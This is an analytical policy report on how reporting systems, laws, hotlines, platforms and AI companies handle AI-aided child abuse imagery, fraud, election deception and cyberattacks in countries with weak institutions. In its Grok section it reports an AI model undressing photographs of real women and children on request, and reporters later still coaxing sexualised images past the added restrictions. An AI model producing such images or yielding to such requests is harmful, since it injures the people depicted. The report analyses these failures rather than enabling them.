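The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. Some 1.5 million reports were linked to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
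|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images in AI training data, reported by Amazon | more than 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in AI training data, reported by others | more than 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploaded pictures and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | more than 7,000 |
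| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | more than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. Only about 182,000 reports, or 12% of the total, described a user who had made or altered abuse images with AI, tried to make them, or possessed them. Experts have confirmed even fewer images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That number is a minimum, because its analysts see only what they find or receive.

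OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it filed a year earlier. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image and also counts follow-up reports on serious cases, so the number of users involved is lower. OpenAI doesn't publish that number. If its users followed the overall pattern, about 97,000 of the 2026 reports would concern people outside the United States.

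### Why the counts rise and fall

India has received more reports than any other country in recent years. The table uses figures from State of Children's *Country-Specific Reports of Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (OCSEA), 2021–2024*, with worldwide totals from Daily Guardian's *PHL Online Abuse Reports Drop 1‑Million Amid SaferKidsPH Push*.

| Country | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2024 | Change |
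|---|---|---|---|
| India | 8.92 million | 2.25 million | −75% |
| Philippines | 2.74 million | 1.72 million | −37% |
| Indonesia | 1.93 million | 1.45 million | −25% |
| Bangladesh | 2.49 million | 1.11 million | −55% |
| Pakistan | 1.92 million | 1.04 million | −46% |
| World | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | −43% |

Abuse in India is very unlikely to have fallen by three-quarters in a year. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* points to platforms starting to bundle related reports into one, and to Meta adopting end-to-end encryption, which prevents it from seeing the content of messages. The drop of a million reports in the Philippines coincided with a national child safety campaign, but it was proportionally smaller than the worldwide drop, so it is weak evidence about the campaign's effect.

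Changes in the law can have equally large effects. In May 2024 the REPORT Act required US platforms to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. The effect was greatest abroad. Between the first and second halves of 2024, trafficking referrals rose by 22% for the United States, 567% for Brazil and 1,186% for the Philippines. The trafficking was presumably happening before the Act, but companies had no duty to report it.

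A law can also stop detection. EU privacy rules forbid some scanning for abuse images unless an exemption is in force. When platforms first lost permission to scan, in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC. An exemption later restored that permission but expired in April 2026. In July, the EU agreed to reinstate the exemption until April 2028.

The data are even less reliable for AI companies. Just over 300 companies filed any reports in 2025, although more than 2,000 had registered to do so, and five companies filed over three-quarters of the total. A country can look safe because its people use an image tool whose maker never reports. Surveys suggest that much goes unreported. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from a study in 11 countries that more than a million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year,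 according to CADE's *UNICEF calls for criminalisation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected. An estimate of affected children isn't directly comparable with a count of reports, but 182,000 reports worldwide still looks low given the number of children affected in those 11 countries alone.

### How many reports does anyone investigate?

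NCMEC can count the reports it sends but not what happens to them. NCMEC's *Data Insights* says that its figures are not the number of cases that police open or investigate. No worldwide count of investigations, arrests or rescued children seems to exist. In 2024, Stanford University researchers published an estimate that 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. Countries with fewer investigators per report may do worse, but the difference can't be measured without figures.

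The number of referrals alone would strain a small police force. Mozambique receives about 59 per working day. If a unit of five investigators (an invented number) spent half an hour reading each one, that would take three-quarters of the unit's time and leave little for investigation. The load can also grow suddenly. Mozambique received about 3,900 referrals in the first half of 2024 and about 11,000 in the second. Very small countries can have the heaviest load for their size. Childlight, a child safety research institute, calculated that the Maldives had the highest rate in South Asia in 2024, at 94 cases per 10,000 people.

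Sorting the reports by urgency helps. In 2025, NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. At that rate, Mozambique would receive roughly one urgent report a week, and even a small unit could follow up on each. But NCMEC can recognise the danger only if the company supplies enough detail.

NCMEC also gives police forces free software for managing the reports. It works in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, but not in Indonesian or Bengali. Indonesia and Bangladesh together received about 2.6 million reports in 2024. Officers there may read English well enough to use the software, but translating its menus is cheap compared with training investigators and needs no decision by a foreign government.

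Police forces consistently say they need more people to keep up with the reports, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025). AI adds to their workload because detectives may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist. According to NCMEC's *Briefly*, one of the main difficulties is telling fully synthetic images from altered photographs of real children, even where both are clearly illegal.

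### Which laws cover an image without a real child

Most countries have a law against child abuse images, but many wrote it with photographs in mind. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), which is separate from NCMEC, reviewed the laws of 196 countries in 2023. Its report, *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that ten had no specific law and 48 had one with serious gaps. Fifteen of those 48 did not cover offences that involve technology, and 28 did not ban possession unless the person meant to distribute the images.

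That review did not cover AI. The best available count comes from *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024), a survey of 61 countries by INHOPE, a network of national hotlines. It found that digitally generated abuse images were illegal in 40 countries, legal in seven, and legal or illegal depending on the context in four, with no information for the other ten. It also found that 55 of the 61 countries banned realistic images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. A photorealistic AI image could fall under either category, so between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the countries surveyed cover it.

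The sample is far from global, since 47 of the 61 countries are in Europe and only Nigeria, South Africa and Tunisia are in Africa. Within it, the legal gaps do not follow institutional capacity. Digitally generated images were illegal in Nigeria and Cambodia but legal in Denmark, Finland and, unless the genitals were explicitly shown, Japan. Enforcing a law takes far more capacity than passing one, and Nigeria may soon need to enforce its own. In the second half of 2024, referrals for Nigeria contained about 600 files that platforms had labelled as AI-made, more than for any other country except the United States, which had 900.

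Cases are hardest where a prosecutor has to prove that the child is real. A wholly synthetic image shows no real child, and if the image is an altered photograph, the police first have to identify the child. Interpol's Baseline list, the strictest international standard, also leaves out AI images. It contains digital signatures of material that would be illegal in any country, and an image qualifies only if it shows a real child.

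International treaties may already close part of the gap. In June 2026 the committees for two Council of Europe treaties stated that both cover AI-made sexual images of children, even when the child is fictional, according to the Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). The cybercrime treaty has 82 member countries and the child protection treaty has 48. But some members signed with reservations that limit prosecution, and the Council of Europe urged them to reconsider. Each member also has to write the treaty into its own criminal law before local police can use it.

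Hotlines, which let the public report abuse images anonymously, are scarcer than laws. They give people who fear the police another place to report. In April 2024 the INHOPE network had 54 hotlines in 50 countries, about a quarter of the world's countries, and only two of them were in Africa. Some countries have hotlines outside the network. Kuo and Raidma examined 49 countries and found that hotlines in only 27 were allowed to send removal notices to internet companies themselves. In the other 22, hotlines had to leave that to the police, so a weak police force also delays the removal of images reported to a hotline.

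### Removing faked images of adults

An adult victim usually wants the image removed before she wants anyone punished. StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL has run since 2021, lets her start the removal herself. She selects the image on her phone or computer, and software there turns it into a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture. Only the fingerprint leaves her device. Participating platforms compare it with the images users upload and can remove any matches. NCMEC's Take It Down offers a similar service in 36 languages for images of people under 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests concerning 273,000 images and videos.

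Fingerprinting needs no police officer or court, so it can work in Ethiopia as well as in Britain. Its limits are mostly technical and commercial:

- **Participation.** Companies join voluntarily, and the sites that exist to host such images have little reason to.
- **Access to the image.** The victim needs a copy, but she may only have heard that one is circulating.
- **New versions.** A fingerprint can survive small edits, but a fresh AI image of the same woman has a new one. Someone with a nudifying app can make fakes faster than she can fingerprint them.
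- **Encryption.** A platform that can't see the content of a private chat can't compare it with anything.

The United States now also has a legal duty to remove such images under the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers both real and AI-made images and is separate from the NCMEC service of the same name. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. For comparison, images that NCMEC asked companies to take down in 2025 stayed up for an average of 2.6 days.

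The act doesn't limit requests to Americans, so a woman in Addis Ababa can send the same request to Instagram or X as a woman in Chicago. But if the platform ignores her, she can't sue under the act. Only the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, can enforce the removal rule, and it has little political reason to take up an Ethiopian complaint. She is therefore most likely to benefit if platforms handle every request the same way, which they might do because checking where each victim lives would take time.

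Other countries have set tougher deadlines. Indian rules in force since February 2026 require platforms to obey takedown orders within three hours, according to AI CERTs. This deadline helps victims only if they can get an official to issue an order. Brazil avoids this problem for children with a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove illegal content promptly without a court order. The ANPD, the regulator that made Meta change its use of Brazilians' data, enforces the law.

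Where no such law exists, a victim can still use StopNCII, report the image under the platform's own rules and ask search engines to stop listing it. If the fake was made from a photograph she took herself, she may be able to make a copyright claim. Demanding money by threatening to publish an image is extortion in most legal systems, whether or not the image is real, but a victim has to go to the police to use that law.

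### Who reports, and who stays silent

Very few victims report anything themselves. Of the 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, about 5,700 came directly from a victim, more than double the number in 2024. WeProtect Global Alliance cites a study of sexual extortion in which only 4% of children had reported it to the platform where it happened.

The young people it consulted gave reasons why victims may not report. A 14-year-old Ethiopian girl said she had never seen people in her country blame the groomer. She said they ask the girl why she let it happen, since it was her own phone. A survivor advocate said of the police, "they will laugh at you", and wanted specialised cybercrime units. A teenager in Britain complained that reporting buttons were hard to find and that platforms often didn't reply. These are individual accounts and can't show how common each reason is. They suggest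 that a badly designed platform can discourage victims from reporting in any country, and that fear of the police is a further obstacle in some.

In Pakistan, adults can turn to a local non-profit, the Digital Rights Foundation, which since 2016 has run a helpline offering legal advice, technical help and counselling for online harassment. It received about 2,500 complaints in 2023, nearly three in five from women. That is roughly one complaint per 100,000 Pakistanis, so the callers are probably a small and unusual minority of victims. They have to know the helpline exists, have a phone they can use in private and be willing to tell a stranger. Women who fear that relatives will punish them for a sexual image, even a fake one, have a strong reason not to call.

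### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, many X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask for a version in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly beneath it. Grok generated around 23,000 abuse images of children in 11 days, according to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample. It covers sexualised images of people who looked like children, not all of which would be illegal everywhere.

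The cause was that X.AI had not built a safeguard into the model, though it could have done so without any government's help. Governments had to respond after the images had spread.

Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok in January, according to CameraForensics' *Child online safety legislation* (2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that lets it require specific changes and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks later. Contrario ICL's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm* (2026) cites an Irish investigation as another sign that governments had begun to examine what platforms themselves had done.

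The block on Grok took effect within days, while a formal investigation can last for months. But a block doesn't delete images already on X or stop a user in another country from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. People can also get around it with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Many British users turned to these networks when new age checks began in 2025.

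The blocks gave the two governments leverage, and both restored access within weeks, after X promised further safeguards. Indonesia has one of the world's largest populations of social media users, so losing it would hurt X. A block by a smaller country would put much less pressure on the company. It would also set a dangerous precedent where the government wants to block its critics too.

X changed Grok in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation on the site to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. It also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where doing so is illegal. In February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised pictures of people, even when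 they told it that those people had not consented.

The last of X's changes made the product's restrictions vary with national law, so users in countries without a clear law on AI-made images could still generate images that users in Britain no longer could. The restriction depends on where the user is, not where the woman in the photograph lives. Even if her country has a strict law and a competent regulator, a man in a country with neither could still generate the image and send it to her neighbours.

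The EU has since agreed to ban nudifying tools. Its governments and parliament also reached a deal to make it a crime to design or distribute an AI system intended to produce child abuse images, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. Member states will have three years after adoption to update their criminal law. A company can comply with the ban on nudifying tools by removing the function everywhere or switching it off only for users in Europe. Removing it everywhere would protect women in Ethiopia at little extra cost, but European law does not require it.

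## Do defences against AI-aided fraud, election deception and hacking work where institutions are weak?

There is a legal duty to report child abuse images, but no similar duty to report a scam script, a faked speech by a candidate or an attempt to break into a bank's computers. An AI company that detects one of these can close the account and choose whom to warn. The people at risk still depend on banks, election authorities, journalists or IT staff, who may hear nothing from the company.

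### A dating agency that did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam against Indonesian men that very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for a fictitious dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to Telegram, where a supposed mentor pressed the men to complete "tasks" such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Each task cost more than the one before, and the men paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

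The scammers called the last payment the "kill". In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200, to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI gives the amount as $12,000, apparently by mistake.) Once a man had sent as much as he could, they blocked him. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on how much each man might still pay.

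OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that had built software on its models. This stopped the scammers from using them for reception, translation and clerical work, and it required no help from any institution in Indonesia. But OpenAI could not recover the victims' money, and scammers who lose their accounts can open new ones or use another company's model. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had already reported bans on networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network in July. These may be different groups, so the reports don't show that any particular ban failed, but the scam business as a whole has clearly survived.

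Most of the chances to stop the scam lay outside OpenAI.

| Stage | Who could interrupt it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Social media platform | Check the advertiser and reject the ad |
| Conversation | OpenAI, Telegram | Close the accounts |
| Phone number for a Telegram account | Phone company | Check who is buying the SIM card |
| Payment | The victim's bank or wallet provider | Question or delay an unusual transfer |
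| Withdrawal | The bank that receives the money | Freeze the account before the money leaves |
| Scam centre | Cambodian police | Arrest the organisers |

OpenAI reports no frozen accounts, refunds or arrests in this case. It describes a second scam, also very likely from Cambodia, in which the scammers posed as US law firms and an FBI unit and offered to recover money people had lost to fraud. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases, but in the second, the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had also issued public warnings. OpenAI mentions no similar warning in Indonesia, though its investigators may not have looked for one.

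Indonesia's financial regulator opened an anti-scam centre in November 2024, where victims can ask to have a scammer's account blocked. By late 2025 the centre had blocked only about 5% of the money that victims said they had lost. Scammers can empty an account within hours, so even a working centre recovers little for people who take days to realise they have been scammed.

The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of men at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and scam workers have reason to exaggerate to their supervisors. The case is direct evidence that criminals used AI to defraud people in a deployment market, but it does not show that Indonesians lost more than Americans would have to the same scam.

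### What African police told INTERPOL

The best recent figures on the capacity to investigate such crimes come from Africa. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, surveyed 49 African countries for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), and 36 responded.

| Answer | Share | Number of countries, if each gave one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few digital forensics tools | 94% | 34 |
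| Cross-border cooperation is the main barrier to investigations | 89% | 32 |
| A dedicated cybercrime law | 83% | 30 |
| Inadequate budgets and specialised staff | 78% | 28 |
| Slow exchange of data between agencies | 72% | 26 |
| A legal framework rated satisfactory or better | 61% | 22 |
| Forensic units with a working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22% | 8 |
| A cybercrime unit with more than 100 people | 17% | 6 |

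Cybercrime laws, like national AI policies, are much more common than the means to enforce them. Seventeen African countries passed or amended cybercrime laws in 2025, but many cybercrime units have fewer than ten people. A unit of that size might manage a handful of cross-border investigations, the kind needed to pursue a scam run from Cambodia.

African banks could often spot a suspicious payment, but they could not freeze the account without a court order, which often took weeks or months. Phone companies also often refused to release records of SIM swaps without a court order. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new card, then uses it to get into the victim's mobile money account. INTERPOL cites a 327% rise in SIM-swap fraud in Kenya.

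These delays come partly from the law, so a parliament could shorten them without buying equipment. But a power to freeze accounts quickly can also be abused. In 2020, Nigeria's central bank had accounts frozen that belonged to people linked to protests against police brutality. The missing equipment that INTERPOL lists includes devices that track mobile phones, which police could use to find activists as well as scammers.

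In the survey, 47% of respondents said they saw AI in cybercrime "occasionally" and 8% said "frequently". These shares match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries, so 20 countries probably see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. INTERPOL combined the two shares and reported that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* repeated the claim. The answers are compatible with AI playing a part in only a small fraction of cases. The fraction could also be large, because most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-made material and may miss it.

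Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, and the total does not separate AI-aided crime from the rest. INTERPOL's account of AI malware also calls for caution, because it describes a program that writes its own attack code as an emerging strain in one chapter and as still an academic concept in another.

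Police forces have a reason to report shortages to an organisation that helps to train and equip them, but their answers have been consistent. According to MENews247, 95% of countries in the 2025 edition reported limited resources, too little training and a lack of specialised tools, and only 30% had formal systems for reporting incidents. The surveys are therefore good evidence that police lack capacity. It is reasonable to infer that AI-aided fraud does more damage as a result, but testing this would require comparing losses and recoveries from the same scam in countries with strong and weak police.

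### What should a chatbot tell a voter?

Election deception can be as simple as a false polling date. The usual defence is to send voters to an official source. Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT directed people who asked how or where to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of state officials who oversee elections. OpenAI counted about a million such answers in the month before the vote. For the European Parliament election in June 2024, ChatGPT directed people to the parliament's own voting website.

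Before India's 2024 general election, Google restricted the election questions that its chatbot Gemini would answer, and it later did the same in other countries. Google's search engine showed voting information from India's Election Commission in English and Hindi. By refusing to answer, Gemini avoids giving a wrong date, but a Tamil speaker who reads neither English nor Hindi has to look for the information somewhere else.

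Directing voters to the right office requires little of local institutions. Nearly every country that holds elections has an authority that publishes the date and the rules for registration. An AI company could keep a list of these authorities, much as ThroughLine keeps a list of helplines, and would need staff to check it before each vote. If a chatbot directs voters to the right office in Ohio but not in Ghana, the company has probably given Ghana less attention.

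Questions about who won are harder. After the US vote, ChatGPT referred people to the Associated Press and Reuters, which report results independently of any candidate. In Kenya's 2022 election, the electoral commission posted the result forms from more than 46,000 polling stations online, so newspapers and citizens could add up the votes themselves. A chatbot could have sent Kenyans to those forms.

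In Tanzania's election of October 2025, the authorities kept the main opposition party off the ballot, and the electoral commission declared that the president had won about 98% of the vote. African Union observers concluded that the election did not meet the union's democratic standards. A chatbot that presented the commission's result as settled fact would have repeated one side's claim. The government also cut internet access for several days, starting on election day, so most Tanzanians could not have used a chatbot during that time.

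Companies therefore need rules for which sources a chatbot should cite on each kind of question. An electoral commission is usually the best source for polling hours, even if it favours the government, because nobody else sets them. For results and allegations of fraud, a chatbot should cite observers and independent journalists as well. Where there are few such sources, it can only explain what is disputed.

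Whitehead (2026), in *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust*, reported that leading chatbots gave inconsistent responses on politically sensitive topics in Africa, and that governance experts feared a loss of public trust. This inconsistency does not prove that the answers changed anyone's vote. It is a fault in the product, so companies can measure and reduce it without waiting for better institutions. But readers can check a doubtful answer more easily in a country with several trusted newspapers than in one where every newspaper repeats the government's line.

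### Telling a fake recording from a real one

A detector of AI-generated media is trained on real and fake recordings to find traces that AI tools leave behind, such as unnatural frequencies in a voice or odd textures around a mouth. It tends to work worse on material unlike its training examples, so a detector trained mainly on clear English speech and light-skinned faces may misjudge a video of a Hausa speaker filmed at dusk. Cheap phones produce noisy recordings, and messaging apps compress these recordings each time someone forwards them. Compression can erase the traces of a fake or make a genuine recording look artificial.

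In 2023 a political opponent of the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, an Indian state, released two audio clips in which the minister seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister said the clips were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had them examined through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a project of the human rights group WITNESS that connects journalists with forensic experts. The experts judged the second clip authentic but could not agree on the first, which was short and noisy. Even this partial answer required several laboratories, and most people accused or impersonated in a local election will never get such attention.

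Lower accuracy matters most when a politician dismisses a real recording as fake. In a hypothetical case, 30 of 100 disputed clips are fake. A detector that is right 95% of the time flags about 28 of the fakes and 4 genuine clips, so nearly nine in ten of its flags are correct. If poor sound and an unfamiliar language cut its accuracy to 75%, it flags about 22 fakes and 18 genuine clips. Almost half of its flags are then wrong, and a guilty politician can cite one of them as evidence that a real recording is fake. A journalist therefore needs to know how a detector performs on local material before publishing its results.

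Verification also has to be fast. On the day of Bangladesh's election in January 2024, a fake video on Facebook showed an independent candidate, Abdullah Nahid Nigar, withdrawing from the race. She won her seat anyway, so the video is direct evidence of an attempt to deceive voters but not of a changed result. In a closer contest, a correction the next morning would have come too late to help because people had already voted.

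In India, a group of fact-checking organisations set up a faster local service in March 2024, a WhatsApp line to which anyone could send a suspicious clip. Such a service can use staff who know the languages and politicians concerned, and pass only the hardest clips to outside laboratories. It relies on the fact-checkers whose funding has become less secure since 2025. Where nobody sorts the clips first, outside experts have to examine every clip themselves or never see most of them.

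Money lost to fraud can be easier to establish than votes lost to deception. INTERPOL describes a deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan man that promoted a fraudulent investment scheme and cost people more than $2 million before the authorities intervened. It is unclear how much of that money a better deepfake detector would have saved. The man could have denounced the video at once without one, but victims who had already paid would still have needed a bank to stop the transfer.

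### Who gets powerful models early

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company gave its strongest model to selected defenders first, so that they could fix flaws before criminals obtained something similar. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. At its launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software.

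Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists 14 of them: eight in Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. None of the 14 is in Africa, and only India is not rich. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* covers India's inclusion.

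Most of the partners maintain software or infrastructure that people use in many other countries, so the partners' location matters less than it might seem. If a partner repairs a flaw in a popular browser, a nurse in Addis Ababa gets the repair when her browser updates. But this doesn't help with software that only Ethiopians use, such as a local bank's app or a hospital's record system, because nobody with early access has a reason to examine it, although attackers with a similar model could.

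Anthropic has good reason to set security requirements, because thieves could gain access to the model through a poorly protected ministry and would also use it against targets in other countries. But the requirements exclude the organisations with the weakest defences, which may need the most help. An agency may fail to meet them because it lacks skilled staff, or because nobody at Anthropic has helped it do so.

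Access also depends on the US government, which in June 2026 ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals everywhere from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, became available worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic negotiated wider access to Mythos. For at least several days, the US restrictions prevented even a capable security team in India from using Mythos 5.

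Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that countries outside these arrangements must deal with risks they had no chance to prepare for. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* proposes that a governing body should choose who gets access, or at least that companies should follow agreed rules and answer to an outside body. The June order complicates that proposal because an outside authority took over the decision and access narrowed. A body that represented more countries might choose differently, but it would have to keep the model from the hostile governments among its members.

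Anthropic has since announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and a plan to expand its scheme for verifying legitimate security researchers. The fund could benefit even countries with no partner, because small companies and governments everywhere use open-source software. Fable 5 blocks some requests that could serve either attack or defence, so a defender in Nairobi who cannot get verified may be refused help that a verified defender in London receives.

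### When publishing a patch increases the danger

A software patch protects only the computers that install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. AI models make that comparison faster. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is more exposed than before it was published.

Let *a* be the chance that attackers hit a vulnerable computer while the flaw is secret, *b* the chance once they can study the patch, and *s* the share of computers that install it. Publication reduces the number of successful attacks if:

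(1 − *s*) × *b* < *a*, or equivalently *s* > 1 − *a*/*b*

Suppose *a* is 5% and *b* is 20%, again with invented numbers. Publication then helps a country only if more than 75% of its computers get the patch. Attacks fall from 50 per 1,000 computers to 10 if 95% get it, but rise to 120 if only 40% do. Attackers may also discover the flaw themselves. If that raises *a* to 20% too, every installed patch helps and withholding the patch protects nobody.

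An organisation may fail to install a patch because it has no IT staff, runs pirated software that cannot update, relies on a machine too old for new versions, or cannot switch off a hospital system for an afternoon. A national response team can help by telling organisations which flaws are urgent. India's team, CERT-In, lists in its *Advisories* a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and 15 basic controls for small businesses. According to INTERPOL's survey, response teams in East Africa coordinate well with each other, while cooperation in Central Africa remains underdeveloped.

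*Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) reports that cyberattacks and outages affected dozens of Ghana's banks in November 2026, some for a week. The central bank said it had no sign of compromised deposits, and the president gave a task force a week to explain the incidents. Banks stayed open longer but lowered the daily limits on accounts and mobile money, which made it harder for customers to use their own money.

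In June 2024, an attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service locked staff out of patient records and forced hospitals to cancel surgeries, according to allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026). The attack is direct evidence that hacking harms essential services. The account does not attribute it to AI, so the case can only suggest what might happen more often if AI makes attacks cheaper.

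### Whom the labs warned about broken cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. An ordinary patch cannot fix them, and the remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the weak algorithms or publish their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

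They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement names no other government they told. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre could therefore assure the British public that the discovery was valid, that criminals were unlikely to exploit it and that people need not worry about their bank accounts.

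The public advice certainly reached governments without such a partner, and they may have received private briefings too. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that US, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had called for a faster move to the new standards. TechCentral's *Do not ignore this* (2026) carried the companies' appeal to South African readers and advised organisations to switch "as soon as possible", but it could not identify which of their systems were weak.

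The advice was also confusing. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against the new standards. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster, without explaining whether this was connected to the research. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). A ministry with its own cryptographers could work out that the November research was no reason to wait, but one without any might have concluded that the old and new systems were equally unsafe.

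Keeping the methods secret was probably still the safer choice. Anthropic had published earlier findings in July, including an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, but its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that they affected no system in use. The December weaknesses affect systems that are in use, so publishing the methods would have helped attackers everywhere at once, and the countries slowest to replace their systems would have stayed exposed longest. Organisations can also adopt the new standards, which are public, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

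That protection lasts only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that other laboratories are working too. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. In Britain, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the rest of the improvement without doing anything. Many Ethiopians will benefit in the same way when they use a recent phone to visit a large international website. But a local bank with old servers has to find every place where it uses the weak algorithms and pay someone to replace them.

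The early warning also gives the US government a temporary advantage over countries that did not receive it. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and knowing about the weakness could help it do both. An intelligence agency can also store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a practical attack. There is no public evidence that the NSA is using the discovery this way, but governments that were not warned cannot rule it out and do not know which of their messages to protect first.

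## What can be done where the institution is missing?

When a bank cannot freeze a scammer's account or a hospital does not install patches, governments and donors can strengthen those institutions, or AI companies can stop more of the misuse before it reaches them. Researchers disagree about which should come first.

### Where the main defence belongs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must be downstream of the model, because a request often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is harmful. A criminal trying to get an employee's password and a marketing firm may both ask for a persuasive email. The harm comes from how the criminal combines the email with other steps, and because those steps aren't part of the request, a model strict enough to refuse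 the criminal would also refuse the marketing firm.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also calls for more downstream defence, mainly because the cost of building a given model keeps falling. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to build capable models, controls on developers reach a smaller share of them. The paper recommends measures that deter misuse, keep it from succeeding or limit the damage, such as criminal penalties, compensation schemes and rerunning a manipulated election.

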